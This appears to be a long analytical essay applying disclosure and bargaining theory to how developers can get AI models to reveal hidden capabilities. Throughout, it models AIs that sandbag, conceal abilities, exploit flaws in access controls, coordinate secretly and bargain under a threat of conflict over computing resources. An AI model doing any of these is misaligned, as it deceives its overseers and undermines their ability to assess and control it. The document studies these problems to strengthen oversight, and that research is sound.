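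Dasgupta also finds that cheap talk can prevent unraveling, but only when the AI's payoff is M-shaped, with two peaks and a dip between them. For example, a developer might retire the weakest AIs, give fairly weak ones an easy job, have no use for those in the middle, give fairly strong ones a hard job, and lock down the strongest. Suppose there are three equally likely levels, and the AI gets 1 if the developer's estimate of its level is 1 or 3, 0 if the estimate is 2, and 3 if the estimate is 1⅓ or 2⅔.

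If AIs can only prove their level or stay silent, and all of them stay silent, the developer's estimate is 2 and the payoff is 0. AIs of levels 1 and 3 therefore prove their levels to get 1, and the developer can then identify all three. When the AIs can also say "low" or "high", level 1 says "low", level 3 says "high", and level 2 chooses at random. The developer's estimates are then 1⅓ for "low" and 2⅔ for "high", every AI gets 3, and none of them proves anything. The words carry some information, because no AI gains by switching words, but the developer would have learned more without them.

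### Checks that make mistakes

In the cases so far, an AI without the ability could not have produced the evidence. Many real checks are less reliable. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 30 percent chance that an AI can do a task, and has a check that passes 90 percent of AIs that can and 20 percent of those that can't. Of 1,000 AIs, 300 can do the task, and 270 of them pass. Of the 700 that can't, 140 also pass. The probability that an AI that passes can do the task is therefore 270/410, or about 66 percent. For an AI that fails, it is 30/590, or about 5 percent.

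A check like this changes which AIs stay silent. An AI without the ability has a one in five chance of passing, so if trying has no downside and silent AIs are judged incapable, it will try too. The estimated probability that it has the ability will then average about 17 percent, instead of the near zero it would get by staying silent. Nearly all the information then comes from the results. If each attempt has a large enough downside for the AI, some AIs without the ability will not try, and a pass becomes stronger evidence.

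Repeating the check helps a lot if its mistakes are independent. Each pass multiplies the odds that the AI is capable by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5, and each failure divides them by 8. Two passes raise the probability from 30 to 90 percent, and three raise it to 97.5 percent. Two passes and a failure leave it at 52 percent. The developer has to see every result for this to work. If the AI runs the check three times in private and shows one pass, the probability is only 47 percent, because almost half of AIs without the ability would pass at least once in three tries.

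False passes on repeated checks are often not independent. If an AI passed the cipher test because it found the key in a file, and the same file is there next time, a second pass adds no evidence. Suppose that 10 percent of AIs without the ability have a shortcut that always works, and the other 90 percent pass one check in nine by luck. The overall rate of false passes is still 20 percent, so a single pass is as strong as evidence as before.

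| Passes in a row | Chance that the AI is capable, if mistakes are independent | Chance that the AI is capable, if some AIs have a shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 66% |
| 2 | 90% | 76% |
| 3 | 97.5% | 76% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 60% |

If an AI may have a shortcut for passing the checks, a long perfect record is evidence that it is using the shortcut. A capable AI that fails one check in ten has only a 35 percent chance of passing ten in a row, while an AI with the shortcut always passes all ten.

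A developer can learn more from a second check by changing whatever might have caused a mistake in the first, such as the machine, the set of ciphers or the way the grader works. Two copies of one model are poor independent graders, because when one accepts a faulty answer, the other often will too. The developer will also find it harder to rule out shortcuts if the AI shows only its answer and not its method.

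### Who chooses the test

When a developer can make only a few checks, it matters who decides what to check. In *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2004) consider a speaker who wants a request accepted regardless of the facts, and a listener who can check only one of two relevant facts. One of their examples is an employer who has time to interview only one of a job applicant's two former employers.

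Suppose an AI has two skills, each with a score from 0 to 1, and every combination of scores is equally likely. The developer wants to make a deal only if the scores add up to at least 1, but it can check only one of them. It could choose which skill to check in advance and require a score of at least 0.5. It could instead let the AI choose the skill and require a score of at least two thirds. Or it could ask the AI to state both scores, toss a coin to decide which to check, and make the deal only if that score matches what the AI stated.

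| Who chooses the skill | Wrong decisions | Accepted AIs that qualify | Rejected AIs that qualify |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer, in advance | 25% | 75% | 25% |
| The AI | 17% | 80% | 12.5% |
| Chance, after the claim | 25% | 67% | 0 |

Glazer and Rubinstein prove that no rule based on a single check does better here than letting the AI choose which score is checked, which gives one wrong decision in six. The AI knows where it is strong, and its choice gives the developer some of that knowledge. The coin toss accepts every AI that qualifies, but it also accepts half of those that do not, because they can report one score truthfully, exaggerate the other and be accepted if the coin picks the true one. The coin toss may still be better for a developer who loses much more by rejecting a good AI than by accepting a bad one.

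Random checking is more useful when the AI needs several skills at once. Suppose the AI may have or lack each of three skills, with all eight combinations equally likely, and the developer wants an AI with at least two. If the AI names two skills and the developer checks one of them at random, 19 percent of decisions are wrong. All the mistakes come from AIs with exactly one skill, which are accepted half the time. The best rule without randomness gets 25 percent wrong. The AI must commit to its claim before the developer picks which skill to check, since an AI that knew the choice could claim that skill truthfully and lie about the other.

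The developer does not need to commit to following the best rule. In the two-skill problems that Glazer and Rubinstein analyze, the speaker can respond optimally to the best rule in a way that gives the listener no reason to depart from that rule. In their 2006 companion paper, the speaker presents the evidence and the listener checks nothing. In that case, the listener gains nothing by committing to a rule or by choosing at random.

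A developer that chooses for itself what to check may still let the AI influence that choice. *Checking Cheap Talk* (Ball and Gao, 2025) models a seller who tells a buyer which features of a product are best, and a buyer who then checks one. For an AI, the features would be skills. The buyer knows that the seller will say whatever helps the sale, but the advice is still worth following at some prices. The table uses one of the paper's examples, in which a product has four features and the number of good ones is equally likely to be anything from zero to four.

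| Skill that the developer checks | Chance of a pass | Average number of good skills after a pass | Average number after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one the AI recommends | 80% | 2.5 | 0 |
| One of the two it recommends | 70% | 2.7 | 0.3 |
| One of the three it recommends | 60% | 2.9 | 0.7 |
| Any of the four, at random | 50% | 3 | 1 |

The developer should therefore discount a pass on a recommended skill and take a failure more seriously, because an AI whose best skill is bad has no good ones. The developer's standard determines how much advice it will accept. If it wants an AI only when the expected number of good skills is at least 2.2, it will follow a list of three but not a shorter one. With a shorter list, it would do better to check a skill the AI left out. An AI that expected this would have a reason to leave its best skills off the list.

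Burdea, Montero and Sefton (2023), in *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information*, had people play games based on Glazer and Rubinstein's. In one version the sender controlled which of two claims would be verified, and in another the receiver did. Receivers did better with partly verifiable evidence than with none.

What the developer can infer from silence also depends on who chooses the skill to be shown. If the AI may show any skill and shows none, the developer learns something about all of them. Under the two-thirds rule, a silent AI has both scores below two thirds, so the developer should estimate each at one third. An AI that passes with one skill reveals much less about the other, because it needed only one high score to pass.

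If the developer names the skill and the AI declines, the refusal is bad news about that skill alone. With two unrelated skills, the estimate for the other skill stays at 0.5.

When a random draw decides which claim is checked, an AI can stay silent before the draw by making no claim, or after it by refusing the check. An AI that makes no claim gives up its chance of a deal, so the developer can assume that it does not qualify. The developer has to count a refusal after the draw as a failure. Otherwise, an AI with one true claim and one false one could withdraw whenever the draw picked the false one, then ask for another draw. Its chance of passing would be 50 percent with one draw, 75 percent with two and about 97 percent with five.

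## Getting disclosure when revealing the evidence is dangerous

An AI may end up worse off for showing evidence of an ability, even if the evidence is complete and the developer can check all of it. Suppose the AI has found a flaw in the software that restricts its network access. If it uses the flaw in front of the developer, it proves that it is good at breaking into systems, and the developer soon repairs the flaw.

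### What the AI stands to lose

Armies have long had the same problem with secret weapons and plans. Fearon noted in 1995 that a state may conceal its strength if revealing it would leave the state militarily vulnerable. Branislav Slantchev's *Feigning Weakness* (2010) analyzes a strong state's conflicting motives. Before a war, the state wants its enemy to know its strength, because that brings a better settlement. But if war comes anyway, it would rather the enemy had thought it weak and prepared badly. Slantchev's example is China, which hid its preparations before entering the Korean War in autumn 1950.

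In *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020), Brendan Green and Austin Long studied when states reveal secret military capabilities in peacetime. Revealing a capability can influence a rival, but the state loses some of its military advantage if the rival adapts. They argue that revealing makes more sense when the rival would struggle to respond or the state could easily replace the capability. By the same logic, an AI that wants to look strong will show general programming skill more readily than a skill that depends on one unpatched flaw. A developer should therefore treat an AI's silence about such flaws as weaker evidence of inability than its silence about general skill.

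The AI may also lose bargaining power, because a developer who knows how well the AI could do without a deal knows the smallest offer the AI would accept.

Outsiders may misuse the evidence too. A working attack on a widely used cipher is useful to criminals whether they get it from the AI, a leaked transcript or a published test report. An AI that cares about this risk, or that has learned in training to refuse dangerous requests, may stay silent even when a higher estimate of its capabilities would benefit it.

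### A bargain over the AI's strength

The loss of bargaining power alone can stop unraveling, even if showing the evidence uses no resources and leaves the ability intact. Suppose an AI and its developer both want control of computing resources worth 1. If they cannot agree, they enter a conflict, which the AI wins with probability *p*. The AI knows *p*, but the developer knows only that it is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. Each side loses 0.1 in a conflict, whoever wins, so conflict is worth *p* − 0.1 to the AI and 0.9 − *p* to the developer. The developer makes one final offer of a share of the resources, and the AI accepts if the share is at least *p* − 0.1.

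If the AI shows nothing, the developer's best offer is 0.1. Raising an offer by 0.01 persuades one more AI in every hundred to accept. Each extra agreement avoids a combined loss of 0.2 from conflict, and the developer gets nearly all of that benefit because these AIs were almost indifferent. But the developer also gives 0.01 more to every AI that would have accepted anyway. These two effects balance when 20 percent of AIs accept. AIs with *p* up to 0.2 therefore take the offer of 0.1, and the other 80 percent of cases end in conflict.

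If the AI proves *p*, the developer offers *p* − 0.1, or nothing if *p* is below 0.1. An AI with *p* above 0.2 gets what conflict would have given it. An AI with *p* below 0.2 does worse than if it had stayed silent and taken the 0.1. No AI strictly gains by proving its strength, so the unraveling never starts. Grossman's seller was in a better position because it both held the evidence and set the price, whereas here the developer sets the terms after seeing the evidence.

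This can change if the developer promises to give *p* to any AI that proves *p*, and the AI believes the promise. Both sides are then 0.1 better off than in a conflict. If all AIs are silent at first, the developer offers silent AIs 0.1, and every AI with *p* above 0.1 does better by disclosing. The developer then offers silent AIs nothing, since they would all accept that, and the rest disclose too.

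| What the AI shows | Developer's offer | Cases that end in conflict | AI's average payoff | Developer's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1 | 80% | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| *p*, with no promise | *p* − 0.1, or 0 if that is negative | None | 0.405 | 0.595 |
| *p*, with a promise to pay *p* | *p* | None | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The second row shows why the developer would like to know *p* and why the AI has no reason to help. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies Fearon's model to AIs with roughly human-level power. He argues that the two sides are especially likely to disagree about who would win because AI capabilities are hard to measure, and he recommends investing in better measurement. A developer that could measure *p* without the AI's help would avoid every conflict in this example and keep almost all of the savings. If it needs the AI's help, it has to leave the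 AI a share of them.

In *From Design to Disclosure*, Ali, Kleiner and Zhang (2024) study a general version of this problem, in which a sender can prove any true statement about its type to a receiver, who then chooses the terms. In their main example, a buyer can prove to a monopolist how much they value a product. Proving the exact value doesn't help the buyer, because the monopolist will then charge that amount.

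The result rests on three assumptions. First, the sender never strictly gains from revealing its type completely, whatever the receiver would otherwise have believed. Second, every statement has a worst-case type, so a skeptical receiver can discourage unexpected statements. Third, as a technical condition, types vary continuously and the receiver's payoff is well behaved. Under these assumptions, the outcome may be full disclosure, none, or almost anything in between. More exactly, suppose the sender could commit in advance to a rule for what the receiver will learn. Any pair of average payoffs that such a rule would produce also arises, exactly or very nearly, in some equilibrium without commitment.

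The meaning of silence in this kind of bargain therefore depends on the equilibrium. In one equilibrium of the example, every AI is silent and the developer's estimate of *p* stays at 0.5. In another, every AI proves *p* and the developer takes silence to mean that *p* is 0. The developer cannot tell from the payoffs alone which equilibrium it is in.

### Coarse tests

A developer that cannot make a believable promise may do better with a less precise test. Suppose the test shows only which of five equal bands *p* is in (0 to 0.2, 0.2 to 0.4 and so on). When an AI proves it is in the second band, the developer's best offer is 0.3, for the same reason that 0.1 was the best offer in the original example. Every AI in the band accepts, because conflict is worth at most 0.3 to any of them.

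Nearly every AI above the lowest band now strictly gains by taking the test. An AI with *p* = 0.35 gets 0.3, compared with 0.25 from conflict, and deliberately scoring in a lower band would only get it a lower offer. No conflicts occur, and each side averages 0.5, as it would if the developer promised to offer *p*. Here the developer makes no promise that it could later break. It offers this AI 0.3 because that is its best response to what it knows.

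The bands can be at most 0.2 wide, which is the combined cost of conflict. If the lowest band ran from 0 to 0.4, the developer would still offer 0.1, and half of the AIs in the band would refuse. The developer must also be unable to learn more than which band the AI is in. If it can reconstruct *p* from the AI's logs, an AI in the second band should expect an offer of *p* − 0.1 instead of 0.3.

### How much trust the AI needs

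In the basic example, even a doubtful promise is enough. If the developer breaks its promise to give the AI *p*, it still has to offer *p* − 0.1 to avoid conflict, and most AIs would have got no more than that by staying silent. An AI with *p* above 0.2 therefore gains on average from disclosing if there is any chance that the developer will keep its promise.

The AI must trust the developer much more if proving its strength also reduces that strength. Suppose an AI has *p* = 0.7 because it knows of a flaw in the developer's access controls, and would have *p* = 0.4 without it. If it stays silent and fights, it gets 0.6 on average. The developer promises it 0.7 for revealing the flaw, but if the developer repairs the flaw and then breaks the promise, the AI is left with 0.3. The AI should therefore disclose only if it thinks the developer is at least 75 percent likely to keep the promise.

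Redwood Research suggests that developers can make up for low credibility by offering more, though an implausibly generous offer may itself be hard to believe. In this example, the developer can offer up to 0.8 before it would do better by choosing conflict. At 0.8, the AI needs only 60 percent confidence in the offer. Below that level of confidence, no offer is acceptable to both sides.

The developer's temptation to break its promise also grows, so the promise is hardest to keep when it is most needed to get the evidence disclosed. After an AI with *p* = 0.7 proves its strength, breaking the promise saves the developer 0.1 if the ability is intact and 0.4 if the developer has repaired the flaw.

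### Showing strength without the method

An AI can avoid some of these losses by proving how strong it is without revealing what makes it strong. Clifton describes a country whose private information consists of its military strength, which determines its chance of winning a war, and the details of a secret technology. The country would never reveal the technology, but the unraveling argument may still work if the country can prove its strength separately, which is difficult.

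The cipher test already partly separates proof of the capability from the method. When the AI returns the random twenty-digit number, the developer learns that it can break the cipher, but learns nothing from the number about how. But the developer also runs the computer the AI works on, and may have a record of its reasoning and of every command it issued. To keep the method secret, the developer would have to agree not to record either, and find a way to show the AI that it had not.

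To test for skill at finding software flaws, the developer could write new programs that contain flaws of known difficulty and ask the AI to find them. A success proves the skill, and the AI gives up nothing it could use elsewhere. The developer can also use targets that are useless to criminals, such as an unused cipher that is about as hard to break as a common one.

Sometimes the evidence has to be a real flaw, because the question is whether the AI can get past the developer's own defenses. Cryptographers have a tool for this called a *zero-knowledge proof*, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, if someone locks a note in a safe, a person who knows the combination can prove it by opening the safe behind a screen and reading the note aloud, while keeping the combination secret.

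To prove a software flaw this way, the AI and the developer first agree on a program and on what counts as breaking it, such as changing a protected file. The AI has a secret input that breaks the program. It represents the program's run on that input as a long series of small calculations, then proves that each step follows from the one before and that the last one leaves the protected file changed. The developer can check this proof without seeing the input. An AI without a working input has only a negligible chance of producing a proof that passes.

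The developer still learns that the program has a flaw, and may take the program offline or rewrite it. The AI can reduce this risk by proving only that it can exploit a flaw in at least one of fifty programs, although a developer with enough at stake might replace all fifty. The proof also shows only that the AI has a working input, which it might have found in a document rather than by discovering the flaw itself. The proof is therefore better evidence of what the AI could do now than of its skill at finding flaws.

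No method of this kind protects the AI's bargaining power if the sensitive fact is strength itself. Even a perfect zero-knowledge proof that *p* is 0.7 would let the developer offer 0.6.

### Conditional disclosure

The AI could also reveal all of the evidence, instead of hiding part of it, to a developer already bound to use it only as agreed. In Clifton's example, the two countries replace the war with a lottery that gives the disclosing country the same chance of winning as the war would have. The disclosing country reveals its strength and technology only if the other country is committed to the lottery and to not using what it learns about the technology.

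*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives an example in which ordinary disclosure fails but conditional disclosure succeeds. Two countries are close to war over territory. One of them has an army that is either weak or strong, and a vulnerable point in one of two places. Inspectors who come to assess the army will also see where the vulnerable point is.

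Suppose two countries dispute a territory worth 1, and war costs each of them 0.1. One country is deciding whether to admit inspectors. It would win a war 80 percent of the time if strong and 20 percent if weak, and its rival thinks there is a 20 percent chance that it is strong. The country would accept an offer of 0.7 whether strong or weak, which would leave the rival with 0.3. Only a weak country would accept 0.1, but offering that leaves the rival with 0.74 on average, so the rival offers 0.1 and a strong country fights. By admitting inspectors, a strong country could get an offer of 0.7, which is no better than war. If the rival then attacked a weak point that the inspection revealed and did damage worth 0.2, the country would end up with 0.5. It therefore keeps the inspectors out. It could let them in under a binding agreement not to attack and to divide the territory 80 to 20, and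 each side would be 0.1 better off than at war.

DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such agreements are possible in general if each side can make both its actions and its disclosures depend on the other side's commitments. Each side submits a device that reads the other's device. If the devices match, both sides disclose everything and carry out the agreed plan. If one side submits a different device, the other discloses nothing and does whatever hurts that side most.

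Under the theorem, any achievable outcome can be an equilibrium if each type of each side expects to get at least as much as it could secure while being punished in this way. This includes every such outcome that is efficient, meaning that no one could be made better off without making someone else worse off. Earlier results of this kind also required that nobody gain by lying about their type. DiGiovanni and Clifton can drop that requirement because disclosures in their model are verified.

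Requiring the devices to match exactly can fail, since two sides with equally good intentions might write them differently. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore also construct a program that simulates the other side's program to predict what it will do. Two such programs could go on simulating each other forever, so each has a small chance at every stage of disclosing and cooperating without checking. A side that departs from the plan can exploit this, but if the chance is 1 percent, it can gain at most about 2 percent of the largest payoff in the game. The programs must also be unable to detect whether they are running for real or inside a simulation, because otherwise a program could cooperate in simulations and cheat in the real interaction.

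### Is the copy genuine?

All of this assumes that the program one side inspects actually controls the other side's behavior. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that the need to prove this is an obstacle, and that handing over source code may reveal the private information the code was supposed to protect. They suggest a secure box in which copies of two AIs inspect each other. The copies report only what the agreement allows, and the box deletes its contents if either tries to send out anything else.

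A developer that trained an AI already has a genuine copy of it. Whether a copy is genuine becomes a question when the AIs belong to different companies, or when an outside examiner has to take a developer's word for which model it is testing. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a system that may help. A company commits to a particular model, then attaches to each response a cryptographic proof that this model produced it. An examiner could use these proofs to check that the model in use is the one it inspected.

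The proofs still add a lot of overhead. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts it at 70 to 95 times. With that much overhead, a company might prove only a small random sample of responses, or only those that matter to an agreement. A proof also does not reveal what goals the model has or whether the company is running a different model elsewhere.

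The AI has the harder problem because it cannot inspect the developer at all. A company has no source code that determines whether it will keep a promise. DiGiovanni and Clifton say that today's human institutions and AI systems are not transparent enough, and cannot commit strongly enough, to meet their assumptions. They present their result as an ideal for bargaining without a trusted third party. For now, a developer and an AI would probably need such a third party.

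### A trusted examiner

An examiner can see the evidence and report only a conclusion. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Evaluators with deep access can instead publish their reasoned conclusions. The update adds that evaluators need expertise and should not hold equity in the company they evaluate.

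METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how this can work. METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's AI research and development. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, say that Anthropic had removed material, and say whether its findings depended on that material.

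Because METR has the right to report the removals, readers can tell that evidence was removed and don't assume it never existed. The arrangement also let METR disagree with the company. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An examiner that could publish only favorable conclusions would be much less informative, because readers would have to wonder what it had left out.

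An examiner could play the same role between an AI and its developer. The AI would show the examiner its method, and the examiner would report that the AI can get past the developer's defenses but would not reveal how. To also protect the AI's bargaining power, the examiner could report only a range, such as *p* between 0.6 and 0.8, and the developer would offer 0.7. The examiner would then be responsible for keeping the test coarse, so the AI would not have to trust the developer to avoid learning more.

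The examiner may be wrong to keep some secrets. If the AI reveals a flaw that criminals could find and exploit, somebody should repair it quickly. The examiner and the developer would have to agree beforehand on which discoveries the examiner must report at once, and tell the AI about these exceptions. An AI would again lose its advantage by disclosing a flaw on that list, so it may ask for payment.

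### Paying for disclosure

Redwood Research's proposal for deals with misaligned AIs includes buying this kind of information. An AI could show that it can reason in ways its overseers do not notice, reveal security flaws it knows about, or explain the signals its copies use to cooperate secretly. The payment would go to a foundation whose trustees represent the AI's interests, since an AI is not a legal person and cannot enforce a contract. Most of the money would stay invested until people could judge whether the AI had kept its side of the deal. If the AI can demonstrate something immediately, Redwood Research recommends paying for it then.

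Evidence of a hidden capability is one of the easier things for a developer to buy from an AI, because the developer can often check it on the spot. Promises to work honestly for a year or never to attempt a takeover are much harder to check. If the AI reveals three flaws, the developer can confirm that they are real but cannot tell whether there is a fourth. The developer should therefore pay for what the AI has shown and treat it as a lower bound on what the AI could reveal.

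Payment can also create bad incentives. An AI that expects to be paid for revealing an ability has a reason to hide it until the offer comes. The developer can reduce this problem by paying no more than it takes to make disclosure worthwhile. An AI that writes software might also plant flaws to sell them later, which the developer can reduce by refusing to pay for flaws in code that the AI or its copies wrote.

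Even entering negotiations is risky for the AI. Redwood Research points out that the developer may learn something and remember it, while the AI by default forgets the conversation. An AI that asks what it would get for admitting to sandbagging has already given some evidence that it is sandbagging. One remedy is for every AI to negotiate as if it had something to hide, and for the developer to ask for evidence only after the AI has accepted the terms. AIs with and without secrets then behave the same way during the negotiation (they "pool"), so taking part reveals nothing. Redwood Research also suggests promising to compensate AIs for the risk and giving them technical guarantees about the privacy of their thoughts while they consider an offer.

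A comment on the Redwood Research proposal suggests training some AIs only to study scheming, not to deploy, and making deals with those AIs. They could be smaller and less capable than the company's best models, which would keep the cost down. But their evidence would be less informative about the deployed models, especially because the comment recommends training the research AIs quite differently.

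### Why not make a fake offer?

A developer controls almost everything an AI sees. It could show the AI a forged contract, invent a foundation, and train the AI on false reports that the developer had honored earlier deals. If the AI cannot tell a fake offer from a real one, it will respond to both in the same way, so a developer that cares only about cost will choose the fake, which is cheaper. A sophisticated AI can follow this reasoning and will conclude that any offer it receives is probably fake. It will then stay silent, so neither honest nor dishonest offers will work.

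Suppose a disclosure is worth 10 to the developer and the payment to the AI is 4. The developer nets 6 from an honest deal and 10 from a fake one that succeeds. But once AIs expect fake deals, they won't disclose and the developer gets nothing, so it would be better off if it were unable to cheat.

One reply is that fakes may not be so hard to detect. An AI could ask for evidence that would be difficult to forge, or ask to negotiate through a particular person whose writing it knows well. An AI that does machine learning research inside the company needs accurate knowledge of the field to be useful, including how well current methods can plant false beliefs in models. It could use that knowledge to estimate whether a forgery this good would cost more than the deal itself. This reply becomes weaker as those methods improve, so a developer has some reason to limit research on them if it wants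 AIs to trust what it says.

Another reply is that the comparison considers only one deal. Later models may learn how the developer treated earlier ones, from public reports or from their training data. With the numbers above, cheating saves the developer 4 now. If it expects to make five more deals worth 6 each, it could lose 30 if later models find out, so cheating is worse than keeping the deal when the chance of that is above about 13 percent. Redwood Research makes a similar point about reputation, and urges developers to protect the short existing record of deals with AIs. The argument is weakest for a developer that expects to make no more deals, or that is so far behind its competitors that it cares only about the next few months.

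The developer can also remove most of the temptation to break its promise by paying independent trustees in advance, since breaking it would then save nothing. Or it could give the AI something to use at once, such as an hour of computing time for a project of its choice. Goldstein expects rapid jumps in AI capabilities to upset long-term bargains, since the side that gains power will want better terms. A small deal completed within an hour is less exposed to this risk. The AI still has to believe that the trustees or the computing time are real.

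Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* proposes three policies to make a company's offers to AIs easier to believe. Under the first, the company would list situations in which honest negotiation matters, such as paying AIs not to sandbag on capability tests, and would neither lie in them nor stage fake versions. The company would have to give up some experiments, because researchers often learn how models behave by putting them in invented situations.

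Under the second policy, the company would include a fixed phrase, an "honesty string", only in messages that are completely true. It would block users from sending the phrase by default, so that outsiders could not use it to make their own claims credible. Researchers could still use invented scenarios as long as they left the phrase out. Redwood Research knows of no way for a language model to check a cryptographic signature without an external tool, which the company could tamper with, so a signature may not be safer than the phrase.

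The third is to compensate AIs afterward for harm they suffered by helping, especially if the company had deceived them. The company would keep its models and the relevant records so that people could work out later what it owed the AIs. An AI that trusted this policy could act on an offer without being sure that the offer was real.

A credible promise of payment gives a strong AI that fears restrictions a reason to show its strength, as does a guarantee that proving more ability will never reduce its permissions. But a company's announcement of an honesty policy is only cheap talk to a model that cannot check it. The policy becomes more believable as the company follows it when doing so means giving something up, for instance by canceling useful experiments or paying for evidence it already has. Forethought adds that the company should be honest not only about the offer but also about any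 information that bears on whether accepting it is in the model's interest. Otherwise the company could keep every promise and still mislead the AI about what its evidence was worth.

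## Whether people and AI models behave as the argument assumes

The unraveling argument assumes that listeners hold silence against senders and that senders expect them to. Economists have tested both assumptions on people since the 1980s, usually with small sums of money at stake. In 2026, researchers ran related games with language models.

### People guessing a hidden number

Jin, Luca and Martin turned the five-level example into a laboratory game in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (2015; final version published in a journal in 2021). A computer drew a number from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and showed it only to a sender, who could report it or say nothing. A report had to be exact and true, so it counted as hard evidence. A receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for closer guesses, and senders earned more for higher ones.

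The game was built to meet six of the seven conditions listed earlier. For instance, every sender had the evidence and could show it for free. Only the remaining condition, that receivers draw the right conclusion from silence, depended on the players.

The 324 players, mostly undergraduates, each played 45 rounds with changing, anonymous partners. Some kept one role throughout and others switched roles at random, but neither group learned the results of any round. A third group switched roles and saw the secret number, the guess and their own earnings after every round. The table shows how often senders reported each number.

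| Secret number | No feedback, fixed roles | No feedback, changing roles | Feedback, changing roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 11% | 11% |
| 2 | 42% | 43% | 50% |
| 3 | 82% | 78% | 85% |
| 4 | 94% | 93% | 96% |
| 5 | 97% | 93% | 95% |

If unraveling were complete, senders would report every number that was 2 or higher. Senders with high numbers nearly always reported them, but without feedback, more than half of those with a 2 stayed silent.

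Without feedback, receivers who saw no report guessed 2.26 on average, though the hidden numbers averaged 1.77. A sender with a 2 therefore usually did better by hiding it. Senders disclosed most 3s but hid most 2s, so unraveling stopped one step early.

People mostly behaved as the argument assumes when they were senders. Jin and colleagues asked the fixed-role senders what receivers guessed after silence. The senders' average answer was 2.27, and the true average was 2.24. In every version of the experiment, more than 85 percent of senders' decisions were consistent with their beliefs about receivers.

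Receivers did worse. Those without feedback thought that senders with a 2 had reported it about 27 percent of the time, when the true rate was about 42 percent. They therefore overestimated how often silence hid a middling number. Many receivers interpreted silence roughly correctly, but many others guessed as if all five numbers were equally likely to be hidden. Raising the payoffs tenfold did not significantly change receivers' losses.

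Always assuming the worst would also have been inaccurate. Without feedback, a receiver who guessed 1 after every silence would have been 0.77 too low on average, while the actual guesses were 0.49 too high. Across all three versions, about 6 percent of silent senders had a 4 or a 5, even though hiding such a number loses money. A developer who wants to rule out a very strong hidden capability should allow for some silences that make no strategic sense.

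### Learning from feedback

Feedback nearly eliminated the receivers' error. The table compares the average guess after silence with the average number that senders had hidden.

| Version | Guess, rounds 1–15 | True average, rounds 1–15 | Guess, rounds 31–45 | True average, rounds 31–45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback, fixed roles | 2.33 | 1.81 | 2.18 | 1.59 |
| No feedback, changing roles | 2.46 | 1.88 | 2.09 | 1.67 |
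| Feedback, changing roles | 2.19 | 1.90 | 1.50 | 1.46 |

Receivers' guesses fell over time in all three versions, but the hidden numbers also fell. In the fixed-role version, the guesses were further from the truth at the end than at the beginning. With feedback, the error fell from about 0.3 to 0.03, and senders with a 2 became more likely to report it.

The error was still about 0.3 in rounds 16–30 and nearly disappeared only in the last 15 rounds. But silences were so rare that a player in the feedback version had to interpret only seven or eight on average over the whole session. After the 45 rounds, Jin and colleagues showed players how often senders in their session had reported and hidden each number, but these general statistics didn't improve guesses in the next five rounds.

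Developers are usually in the same position as the receivers who got no feedback, because they may never find out whether an AI that declines to demonstrate a skill has it. Their testers are therefore likely to overestimate silent AIs that are trying to look capable, and may not get better at judging them with experience.

The developer could provide the missing feedback by training its testers on models whose scores it already knows. Each model would show or withhold results under a known incentive, the testers would estimate its score, and the developer would then tell them the answer. The practice cases should resemble the real ones. Jin and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment by Li and Schipper in which people had trouble applying what they had learned with one set of possible numbers to another.

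A developer can also tell the AI how it will interpret silence. Senders in the experiment decided whether to disclose based on what they expected receivers to guess, so an AI would probably disclose more to a developer known for treating silence as level 1 than to one known for guessing level 2.

Naive testers do less harm in a permissions test, where silence should usually leave the developer's estimate unchanged anyway.

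### Markets and missing evidence

Some older experiments came closer to full disclosure. In *Theories and Tests of Blind Bidding in Sealed-bid Auctions*, Forsythe, Isaac and Palfrey (1989) ran laboratory markets in which sellers knew an item's quality and could reveal it or sell the item unseen. Buyers did not immediately assume the worst about unseen items, but the prices and qualities of those items unraveled over time, and by the end the theory predicted behavior well.

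In *Does manager voluntarily disclose private information?*, Ueeda (2001) ran 16 more markets, each with one seller and three bidders. Sellers who could not lie generally disclosed everything. Even those with the worst items usually did, although they had nothing to gain. Sellers who could lie tended to overstate the value, but bidders discounted their claims. Ueeda also doubted that all the earlier experiments had shown full disclosure as clearly as reported, and mentioned a 1996 study by Chow and colleagues that did not find it.

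Buyers in these markets competed with one another and lost money when they paid too much for an unseen item, which may have taught them to be skeptical. But Jin and colleagues point out that auctions can introduce other biases, so their game is a cleaner test of how people interpret silence. Their game is probably also the better guide for a developer, because a developer questioning an AI has no rival bidders and seldom finds out when it has judged the AI's silence too favorably.

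In all these experiments, receivers knew that the sender had evidence. *Voluntary Disclosures When Seller Level of Information Is Unknown* (King and Wallin, 1991) studied sellers who might have no information. *Strategic Disclosure of Demand Information by Duopolists* (Jansen and Pollak, 2015) reports that results from this line of work were consistent with sellers revealing good news and hiding bad news.

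Jansen and Pollak ran a similar experiment in which pairs of players acted as competing firms. Each firm might or might not learn whether demand was high or low. A firm that knew the level of demand could prove it, but a firm that did not know could not prove its ignorance. In some versions the firms chose how much to produce, so each wanted its rival to expect low demand and produce less. In others they chose prices, so each wanted its rival to expect high demand and charge more. Players who chose quantities disclosed low demand more often than high demand, and those who chose prices did the opposite.

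Players therefore hid the same fact in one game and revealed it in the other, depending on what they wanted their rival to believe. This supports the earlier advice to find out what the AI wants others to believe before interpreting its silence.

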